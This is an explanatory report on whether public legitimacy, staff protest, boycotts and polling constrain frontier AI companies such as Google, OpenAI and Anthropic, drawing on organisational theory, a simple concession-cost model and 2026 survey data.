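# Does public legitimacy constrain frontier AI companies?

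## What legitimacy is and who can withhold it

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on engineers, paying customers, investors, and the officials who decide whether a data centre is built or a product stays on sale, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Legitimacy is the shared belief that an organisation's conduct and its power to decide are proper by society's norms. A company that loses legitimacy may find cooperation harder to get. It is less clear whether the loss also changes what AI companies do, and Google's record contains evidence on both sides.

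In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. At least 12 resigned, and Google let the contract expire, The Next Web reported. In April 2026 more than 600 employees signed an open letter against a deal to put Google's Gemini models on the US military's classified networks. Google signed the contract the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, but Google had not backed down. Management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military, Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

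The later protest may have failed where the earlier one worked because staff disapproval has lost its force at Google. Or disapproval alone may never have had much force, and the 2018 protest may have worked because the company feared losing engineers it could not easily replace. Current and former employees told Nolan that threats to resign carry less weight than they did. One who had quit over Maven blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and added that Google had since shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder to organise. By the time of the later protest, OpenAI and xAI had also accepted similar terms, and Anthropic, which refused them, was on its way out of the Pentagon. Because so much differed between the two years, comparing them cannot show how much approval matters. Answering that requires knowing who objected, what they could withhold and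 how badly the company needed it.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

Much of the research on organisations starts from the definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which describes legitimacy as a generalised perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate, given the norms and beliefs of the society around it. "Generalised" means that people form an overall judgement, so legitimacy may survive a single scandal, but repeated scandals weaken it. "Perception" means that an organisation can break norms without losing legitimacy if nobody notices. This matters at Google, where a researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon contract, because management had never clearly announced it.

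Suchman combined two bodies of work. Writers in the strategic tradition treat legitimacy as a resource that managers win from outsiders and can lose through bad management. Writers in the institutional tradition treat it as a set of background beliefs that managers share with everyone else and cannot easily control. An AI company might fit either description. It may calculate how much a protest will hurt it, or it may never consider some options because nobody in the industry would find them normal.

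The article sorts legitimacy into pragmatic, moral and cognitive forms.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. Reinecke and Bommel's work on moral legitimacy describes the people who grant the pragmatic kind as calculating and looking for a favourable exchange. A software firm gives an AI company this kind of support when it renews its subscription because the model writes good code, and it will stop when a better or cheaper model appears.

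Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the activity is right, whoever gains from it. The Google employees who wrote the April 2026 letter made a moral argument. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, told Nolan about long-standing pride in "doing AI for good" and the fear that the same work might now harm people.

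Cognitive legitimacy is harder to notice, because people recognise an organisation as a familiar type of thing and don't question its existence. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing can be read as a bid for this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company as claiming a grand mission while trying to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Contract terms can also come to be taken for granted. The Google researcher suspected there was a hope that people had moved on from the fight over military AI and would treat the new terms as "the new normal".

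A person can grant a company one kind of legitimacy and refuse it another. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* mentions a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even where it conflicted with her ethics. Her use would count towards a company's user numbers, but it wouldn't show moral approval.

### Reputation, trust and legality

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with legitimacy.

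Reputation is what people expect of an organisation, judged from its record and compared with its rivals. Companies can be ranked by reputation, whereas legitimacy is more like a threshold that all of them might pass or fail. In June 2026 an analyst told O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, that OpenAI seemed to be losing ChatGPT's early lead to Google and Anthropic. A person could agree that OpenAI was losing standing against its competitors without doubting its right to operate. Conversely, residents who fight a data centre may object to any AI company building there, regardless of how they would rank the companies.

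Trust is a willingness to rely on someone whose conduct you cannot check. Under Google's contract, its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that these words put no duty on the Pentagon that a court could enforce. According to the protest letter, Google also cannot monitor use on networks cut off from the internet. Anyone reassured by the contract is therefore trusting the military. But trust does not guarantee legitimacy, because someone can think a company honest and competent and still deny that a private firm should settle such matters.

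Legality is the easiest concept to separate from legitimacy, because the Pentagon dispute was about the difference between them. The government wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose". The experts Nolan consulted said that under current US law, agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. Many people who objected to the contract feared uses that the law permits.

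People often confuse the descriptive question of whether a company's power is accepted with the normative question of whether it should be. Anthropic's seven co-founders together control just over half of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The normative question is whether any seven people ought to have that position, and the descriptive question is whether staff, customers and governments go along with it. The answers can differ, since the public may accept a power it has good reason to reject, or reject one that does no harm. This report is mostly about the descriptive question, which has the advantage that anyone can compare what critics demanded with what the company then did.

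### The companies and who controls them

Five companies come up repeatedly, and their ownership changed a good deal in 2025 and 2026.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation: a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In October 2025 the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees the rest. The shares do not trade publicly. Sam Altman, the chief executive, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview that Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported, and in November Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, thought 2027 likely.
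- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation. It joined the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported. The co-founders control it together with a trust that elects most of the board.
- Google DeepMind is part of Google, and so of Alphabet, a listed company in which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes.
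- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a listed company too. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, has long held most of the votes.
- SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now contains his AI business, xAI. It went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion.

Anthropic has taken investors' money while giving them little control over the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the co-founders own a single special share through a joint company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no claim on profits. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy, and Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google hold stock that has no vote, with narrow exceptions. Unequal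 voting rights are common among technology companies: 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the whole design as insulation from investor pressure. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, however, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, which gives staff a formal power that a petition would not give them.

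### Exit, voice and what each audience can withhold

An audience here is a group whose approval a company needs because the group can withhold something. Such a group can object in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman named in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A complaint carries more weight from someone who might leave. But where leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation no longer hears their complaints. Loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to argue. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon contract, which he could hardly have done from outside the company.

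| Audience | What it can withhold | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Labour | Resign, or turn down a job | Petitions, open letters, public criticism |
| Customers | Custom | Cancel, or switch to a rival | Complaints, calls for a boycott |
| Investors | Capital | Sell, or decline to buy | Shareholder votes, if the shares carry any |
| Regulators, courts and local councils | Permission | Refuse or withdraw approval | Inquiries, hearings, warnings |
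| Voters | Votes | Abandon an official or a party | Campaigns, public meetings |

The table omits journalists and campaign groups because they rarely have anything of their own to withhold. They influence companies through the groups that do. Voters, too, usually influence companies indirectly. In April 2026, Axios reported, a company lost its permission for a $6 billion data centre in Missouri after voters removed half the city council over the project.

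An audience's power to withhold something matters only as far as the company needs that thing. The analyst told O'Brien that OpenAI has few other places to raise the enormous sums it needs to cover its costs, so investors who stayed away would hurt it quickly. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand when it filed to go public, so it could more easily wait out a bad year in the markets. But it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it can't do without investors indefinitely. In Hirschman's terms, Anthropic's public shareholders are in an odd position because they can sell whenever they like but their votes decide almost nothing.

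Exit also puts little pressure on companies when they all behave alike. Hirschman noticed that competing firms with the same fault can trade their unhappy customers. A subscriber who left ChatGPT for Gemini over OpenAI's Pentagon contract would soon have been paying Google, which had its own Pentagon agreement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared the public parts of the two agreements and thought Google's terms looked "strictly weaker".

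### When audiences want opposite things

A company that depends on several audiences may be unable to satisfy them all. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars or discourages the use of a supplier's products in defence work. OpenAI accepted the terms and kept the government's approval, but staff dissented, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google signed later, on terms that legal experts thought more permissive, and met less scrutiny than OpenAI had. How strongly an audience reacts seems to depend partly on which company offends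 it first.

Public statements have the same difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis". People who want candour from the industry may think better of him for it, but potential customers may be scared off. Altman dismissed such talk as "fear-based marketing". Anthropic wrote its filing for a third audience, investors, and Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

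The audiences also overlap. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so an engineer who objects to a profitable contract may also gain from it as a shareholder. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI for the public's benefit holds its wealth in OpenAI. It had about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

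## When a company gives in to pressure, and how to tell

A company with an angry audience has to work out how much harm the anger might do and what it would have to give up to calm it. In *Private Politics*, the economist David Baron (2003) used the term "private politics" for disputes that the parties settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts. The boycott of ChatGPT and the petitions at Google were private politics. A bill or a lawsuit belongs to public politics, but the two often overlap, since a company may offer a voluntary change in the hope of avoiding a compulsory one.

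### A simple model

A company under pressure can ignore its critics, make a symbolic concession, or make a substantive one. A symbolic concession answers critics in words or form but leaves the disputed conduct unchanged. A new advisory council might be an example. A substantive concession changes the disputed conduct and requires the company to give up something of real value, such as a contract.

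Suppose the critics could do the company harm of size L, through lost sales, resignations or a refused permit, and let p be the probability of that harm if the company does nothing.

- Ignoring the critics costs pL, the chance of the harm times its size.
- A symbolic concession costs c + p'L, where c is the price of the gesture and p' is the risk that remains after it.
- A substantive concession costs C. The model assumes that real change removes the risk altogether.

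The company chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. In an invented example, L is $500 million, c is $10 million, C is $150 million, p is 0.4 and p' is 0.1. Ignoring the critics has an expected cost of 0.4 × 500 = $200 million. The gesture has an expected cost of 10 + 0.1 × 500 = $60 million, and real change costs $150 million. The company therefore makes the gesture and continues the conduct that people objected to.

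Either of two changes would reverse this. If outsiders can check what the company does, they will soon notice that the gesture was empty, and p' might rise to 0.38. The gesture would then cost 200, more than real change. If nobody can check but a rule requires the company's rivals to make the same change, the company will lose less business to them by reforming. C might then fall to 40, below the 60 that the gesture costs once the remaining risk is counted.

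| Case | Ignore | Symbolic concession | Substantive concession | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 200 | 60 | 150 | Symbolic |
| Outsiders can check (p' = 0.38) | 200 | 200 | 150 | Substantive |
| A rule binds rivals too (C = 40) | 200 | 60 | 40 | Substantive |

Checking doesn't have to be perfect. With the starting numbers, the gesture costs more than real change once p' passes (C − c)/L, or 0.28. If the public cared so little that p were only 0.1, ignoring the critics would cost 50 and the company wouldn't even need the gesture.

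The model leaves out a good deal. Executives have to guess at p and L. Real change may not end the risk, because critics may ask for more or another group may object, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic kept its limits on military use. Some executives may also change course because critics have persuaded them, and the model has no term for that.

### What activists threaten and when it works

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) presents a fuller version in which the activists also make choices. A group makes a demand, promises a reward if the company meets it and threatens harm if it refuses. The company gives in when the change would cost it no more than the reward and the harm combined. In the simpler model, C corresponds to the cost of the change and pL to the threatened harm. A reward, such as public praise that brings in customers, would lower C.

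Activists do not know in advance whether a company tends to yield to pressure. Baron and Diermeier showed that activists do best to choose an issue with strong public support and a target that is likely to yield and would find it expensive to fight. The more responsive a company seems, the more activists demand and the greater the harm they threaten. They also demand more of companies that behaved better to begin with. A lab with a reputation for listening may therefore face more campaigns than one that never answers its critics.

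Fighting back is a fourth option. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a contested campaign succeeds with probability θh/(θh + f), where θ is the public's support for the campaign, h is the harm the activists threaten, and f is the effort the company puts into resisting. If θ is 1 and the company's effort equals the threatened harm, the campaign has a one in two chance of succeeding, and doubling public support raises that to two in three.

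The best-known test of when companies yield is Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), which examined boycotts of US corporations that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to a university summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies conceded more often when the press covered the boycott heavily, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference.

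Executives seem to worry more about the publicity than about lost sales, and they may be right to. King said in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Consumers tend to buy out of habit, and many boycotters were never the company's customers. In the model, coverage raises p, and a damaged reputation makes it rise faster.

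The 37% figure is probably too high for boycotts in general, because companies likely ignored most of those that no newspaper covered. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* reported on a later study of 210 boycotts, which found that about 22% ended with the company giving way. The link between coverage and concessions also doesn't prove that coverage caused the concessions, because a complaint about serious wrongdoing will attract reporters and also be harder for the company to defend against.

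A boycott can hurt a company through investors and politicians who take no part in it. King found that targeted companies' shares fell by half a percent on average after a boycott was announced and, if it lasted, by 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes a study which found that after a boycott, politicians returned more of the company's campaign donations, Congress invited it to testify less often, and it won fewer government contracts. Winning fewer contracts would matter to any lab that sells to the military.

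### Rules adopted for show

A company can make symbolic concessions easily because organisations can keep their rules separate from their work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt the departments, programmes and procedures that their society considers proper, because these bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. These rules often conflict with efficiency, so organisations keep them visible to outsiders while daily work follows practical needs. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers maintain it by setting vague goals, not collecting data on results and making inspections ceremonial. A hospital, for example, may focus on treating patients and avoid finding out how many it cures.

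Decoupling can happen without anyone being cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought that confidence and good faith among both staff and outsiders sustain it, so the people who wrote a rule may believe in it. Decoupling is easier where outsiders have trouble judging the result. A carmaker has less room for it than a school does, because customers and governments can inspect a car. An AI company that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities is more like the school, because outsiders see only as much of the testing as the company allows.

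*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes two boycotts that ended differently. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced it would raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes the group considered indecent. After two months the chain ran a costly newspaper campaign declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

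Burger King's response was fairly typical. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 cases of a company facing a boycott. They counted the company's press releases about good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, in the six months before the boycott was announced and the six months after. The average rose from 2.4 to 3.4, while the companies' other press releases did not increase. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. The increase was larger when the boycott got more coverage. It was also larger for companies with a high reputation, unless they had already been publicising a lot of good works.

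Together with the 2008 study, this suggests that companies with good reputations tend to respond with publicity, while those whose reputations have declined are more inclined to give in. One explanation, in terms of the model, is that a gesture from a respected company may reassure more people and so leave a smaller p'.

There is also some evidence that companies are more likely to keep their promises when someone checks. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which fits both of the changes that led to real reform in the model. They were also more likely to follow through when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. The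 model would not predict this second finding, which suggests that some managers wanted to comply for reasons other than cost. Plants with poor records followed through less, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Activists can do some of the watching by providing "another set of eyeballs", as Short told Ruvinsky in *Virtue or Else*.

A symbolic gesture can also give critics leverage later. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of companies with a board committee on social responsibility rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing a social-responsibility report rose from almost none to about 26%. Kellogg Insight describes such changes as opening doors for activists. Critics can write to a committee even if the company set it up for show, and they can quote a published report as a standard for the company to meet.

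### Whether competition leaves room to concede

A sceptic would answer that for frontier AI companies, the costs of real change always outweigh the benefits. Hermle made this case in July 2024 in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, which only the largest technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can pay for. They have little reason to back a lab that might hold back a finished model on altruistic grounds when they could fund a less cautious one or build their own. A lab that puts safety ahead of profit will therefore lose its backers and fall behind, almost regardless of its founders' intentions, and a less cautious lab will take its place.

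If that is right, a lab's voluntary safety rules last only until its leaders find them inconvenient. Hermle pointed out that Meta had published no such rules at the time and that its AI business did not seem to have suffered. In an open letter that Ferreras quotes, current and former AI company employees wrote that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and doubted that special corporate structures would be enough to change this.

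The sceptic is in effect claiming that C is huge, because it includes all the money and computing power that would go to a rival. If C is 1,000 in the invented example, the company never reforms, however closely outsiders watch, because it loses only 200 by ignoring them.

But a company that cares only about profit can still give way. The company in the model is like this, and it chooses real change in two of the three cases in the table. Legitimacy can be profitable. Meyer and Rowan held that organisations which conform to society's expectations gain resources and are more likely to survive, and the losses that boycotted companies suffer in share price and government contracts support this. Hermle accepts some of this, since a safe and reliable AI model is often the best product to sell. The disagreement is about demands that cost a lab more than they bring in. Hermle's main example is outside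 regulation, which labs can be expected to oppose or to shape in their own favour.

One weakness in the reply is that the organisations Meyer and Rowan described earn legitimacy from what people can see, so a gesture may earn as much of it as a real change unless somebody can tell the two apart. The sceptic's argument also implies, awkwardly, that pressure for a common rule could succeed where pressure on one company fails. If reform hurts a lab because its rivals gain an advantage, the same demand will hurt each lab much less when it applies to all of them. Hermle also concludes that safety is a job for public policy.

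The labs' conduct can help decide between these views. If the sceptic is right, we should expect labs to offer gestures and easy changes, and to withdraw even those when they become burdensome. It would be strong evidence against the sceptic if a lab kept a burdensome change for years without legal obligation or commercial gain.

### Five tests of cause

Even a real change that follows a protest may have had another cause. The contract may have been losing money, or a new law may have been on its way. Five tests help separate these possibilities.

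- Timing: the company should have changed course after the pressure began, and soon enough for the pressure to explain it. McDonnell and King's six-month windows are one way of measuring this. If the company had already approved the change before anyone complained, the pressure did not cause it.
- Stated reasons: what executives say counts for more when it embarrasses them. Altman's apology for OpenAI's Pentagon deal is better evidence than a statement of company values would be. Internal messages and sworn testimony are better still.
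- Cost: the question is what the company gave up by behaving differently. Burger King's advertisements were expensive, but the money went on publicity.
- Durability: a concession should outlast the attention that produced it. Google let its Project Maven contract expire after the 2018 protest, and eight years later it signed a broader military deal. A reversal does not prove that the first concession was empty, since the pressure may simply have faded.
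- Comparison with rivals: if similar companies under less pressure made the same change, something else probably explains it. McDonnell and King matched boycotted companies with others of similar size and reputation. With so few frontier labs, close matches are hard to find.

A response can pass some of these tests and fail others. Burger King was clearly responding to the boycott, so it passes on timing, but it fails on cost.

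### Pressure that leaves no trace

The tests work only on visible pressure. If executives drop a plan because they expect an outcry, no petition circulates and nobody records a concession. The visible cases are therefore not a fair sample of the times public disapproval made a difference.

Such cases may be common. *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) describes how more firms began to regulate themselves to avoid becoming targets after activists learned to reach companies through their suppliers and distributors. In a worked example by Baron and Diermeier, a company can head off a campaign by doing much less than the activists would have demanded. If the activists think the company has a 60% chance of yielding, a voluntary change worth 30% of the demand is enough to make the campaign not worth running. But the activists must be able to promise credibly that they won't come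 back for the rest. Otherwise they can treat the change as the new starting point, and the company has less reason to move first.

Early reform by rivals also makes it hard to measure a campaign's effect by comparing companies. When several firms fear the same campaign, each has a reason to improve enough that activists target someone else, so a single campaign may change the whole industry. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened a rule after a protest against one of them, comparing the three would not reveal the protest's effect.

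There is also an error in the opposite direction. Activists prefer targets they expect to yield, so their campaigns' success rate overstates how often the same pressure would work on a company picked at random. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Companies that give in to pressure rarely admit it. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company that shows it gives in easily invites bigger demands, so it does better to say it had planned the change all along. Its denial is therefore weak evidence that the pressure failed. Activists' claims of victory need the same caution, because activists depend on supporters who want to see results.

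## What the public thinks of AI companies, and how companies try to change it

In Baron and Diermeier's model, a campaign is more likely to succeed when more of the public supports it, so a low opinion of AI companies ought to help anyone trying to change them. How low that opinion looks depends on whether pollsters ask about the technology, the companies or the people who run them.

### Views of AI, its makers and their leaders

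American opinion of AI itself is mixed and leans negative. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2021, when 37% were more concerned, and 2023, when 52% were, although Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, took the survey as a sign that scepticism was "skyrocketing". Concern has kept climbing only among adults under 30, from 39% in 2024 to 55%. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but about the same as in 2023.

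Opinion can also move quickly. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), a survey from 1 to 5 October, 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Net favourability among Republicans rose by 16 points. President Trump had held a summit with technology companies a few weeks before the October survey and argued that they should "self-regulate", which may explain some of the Republican shift. Some of it may also be chance, since a poll's sample of any one group is smaller than its full sample. Many of these views are probably not firmly held.

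Views of the companies are worse. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five people are not fans of the AI giants. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular. The order is similar in the US, where *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI tenth for distrust among 198 industries tracked by the polling company Morning Consult, with tobacco first. Tobacco companies have stayed in business with worse ratings, so dislike alone is unlikely to shut down an AI company.

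Individual brands do better than the industry. Morning Consult asks people whether they trust each brand to do the right thing, and these were the answers for four of them in March and April 2026:

| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | Don't know or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% |

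More people trust each of these brands than distrust it. Yet when Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults on 6 May whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, distrust of "AI companies" exceeded trust by 14 points. People also distinguish between products and the companies that make them. Trust in ChatGPT, for example, exceeds distrust by 18 points, about twice OpenAI's margin.

The companies' reputations differ widely too. In the Axios Harris ranking of the 100 most visible brands in America, published in May 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to The Washington Times (2026). OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but Axios (2026) reports that the gap is now 12 points. Anthropic's gap is 1 point. Anthropic first entered the ranking after it refused the Pentagon's terms, so there is no earlier score to show whether the refusal helped its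 reputation.

The most negative figures are about executives. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, reports that a majority distrusted each of them. Distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, and was about 75% for Amodei. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, puts it at 71% for Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman.

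These numbers probably overstate the hostility. Nadella's 65% distrust and 35% trust add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as not knowing him. Navigator Research let adults of all ages say that they didn't know a name, and 83% were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman. More respondents still viewed them unfavourably than favourably, by 12% to 6% for Amodei and 22% to 13% for Altman. It's hard to believe that three-quarters of young adults had a settled view of Amodei, even if they know these men better than older adults do.

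YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll on 13 November, asked about the leaders as a group, which avoids the problem of unknown names. But the answers still depend on the wording. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, wrote that most American voters don't trust AI leaders to make decisions "in society's best interests". When Morning Consult gave people a list of statements about AI companies, only 12% agreed that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither.

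### Why people use products from companies they distrust

More than a billion people use AI products, and in the United States use has grown while trust has slipped. Morning Consult found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust (trust minus distrust) in ten leading AI brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found rising use and worsening views. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

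The people who dislike AI and the people who use it are largely different people, so the gap between opinion and use is smaller than it looks. In Navigator Research's October survey, 56% of Americans used AI weekly, but only 35% of those with an unfavourable view of AI reported using it. Since 45% had an unfavourable view, about 16% of adults use AI despite disliking it. The share who use AI and distrust only the companies may be larger.

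People may use products from companies they distrust because they seldom think about the companies, and the evidence supports this. In the October survey, 83% of Americans were hearing news about AI, but most could not identify Altman or Amodei. In Morning Consult's tracking, nearly three-quarters had no opinion of Anthropic. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked people who never use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited concerns about data privacy or accuracy. The companies' conduct was not among the five reasons offered, so the survey cannot rule it out as a motive.

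Dependence explains some of the gap. The student who felt she had to learn AI to compete for jobs is one example, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work. Young adults also fit this explanation, because they use chatbots more than older people do and are among the most worried about AI. In Pew's June survey, 73% of those under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. But about half of all adults don't use chatbots, and 92% of the AI users in the Navigator Research survey use it for personal reasons, so a good deal of use must be voluntary.

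People may also see nobody better to turn to. Americans trust AI companies to use AI responsibly slightly more than they trust large technology companies, and much more than the federal government. Pew found that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in the CNBC poll only 36% of young adults wanted an independent expert body to set the rules. This helps explain why distrust has not produced agreement on a remedy, but it is a weaker explanation of why people keep using the products. Trust does not seem to determine which product they choose. Gemini has a wider margin of trust than ChatGPT, but 44% of adults use ChatGPT and only about a quarter use Gemini.

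The best explanation is that people judge the product and the company by different standards. In a Morning Consult poll about AI's effects over the next five years, more people expected good effects than bad on healthcare and their own daily lives, but many more expected bad effects than good on privacy and democracy. This matches the distinction between pragmatic and moral legitimacy. A person can find a chatbot useful and still think its maker has too much power.

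High use and high trust can go together. Trust in ChatGPT exceeds distrust by 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, compared with 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. In Japan, use of ChatGPT and Gemini each grew by more than 15 percentage points in a year, and trust also rose. A company that is losing approval at home may therefore be gaining it in markets where it hopes to grow.

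### What surveys cannot show

A poll records how people say they feel about a company, but not what they are prepared to withhold from it. A subscriber who tells a pollster that she distrusts OpenAI and then renews her subscription has cost the company nothing. In the model of concessions, a poll gives some idea of how much support a campaign could find, but it doesn't measure how much the campaign could harm the company or how likely that harm is.

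Polls also do little to explain why a company changed course when it did. Pew's measure of national concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, so its changes can hardly explain any particular decision since then. Executives may watch other numbers, such as cancellations, or listen to a much smaller group, such as their own engineers.

General distrust has more effect when people direct it at a specific decision that somebody can block. An Annenberg Public Policy Center poll cited by Common Dreams (2026) found that more than 60% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their areas, and these people can take their objection to a local council. About two-thirds of Americans told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, but people who think it is moving too quickly have no obvious place to take that concern.

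### Advertising, warnings and the race with China

Companies often try to improve these ratings without changing the conduct behind them. McDonnell and King found that boycotted firms publicised more good works, and AI companies can use similar tactics.

Conventional advertising presents the product as helpful and familiar. Paul Argenti, a corporate reputation expert at Dartmouth College, recalled Google's early advertisements, in which a father sends messages to his daughter. He told Axios that Google and Microsoft have "more savvy" communications than the frontier labs. Gemini was the only leading AI brand to gain much trust in the United States in the year to April 2026, which fits his view. But Google was already well known, so its advertising may explain little of that gain.

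In August 2026 Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with causes that go back decades. Common Dreams reports that he did not think any positive publicity campaign could turn opinion around, and that "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might. The same month Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word manifesto promising "personal superintelligence for everyone". Russell Brandom, the AI editor of TechCrunch, expected it to fail because people remember their experience with social media, and because Facebook and Zuckerberg are unpopular. Meta had recently been ordered to pay nearly $1 billion over harms to children and teenagers.

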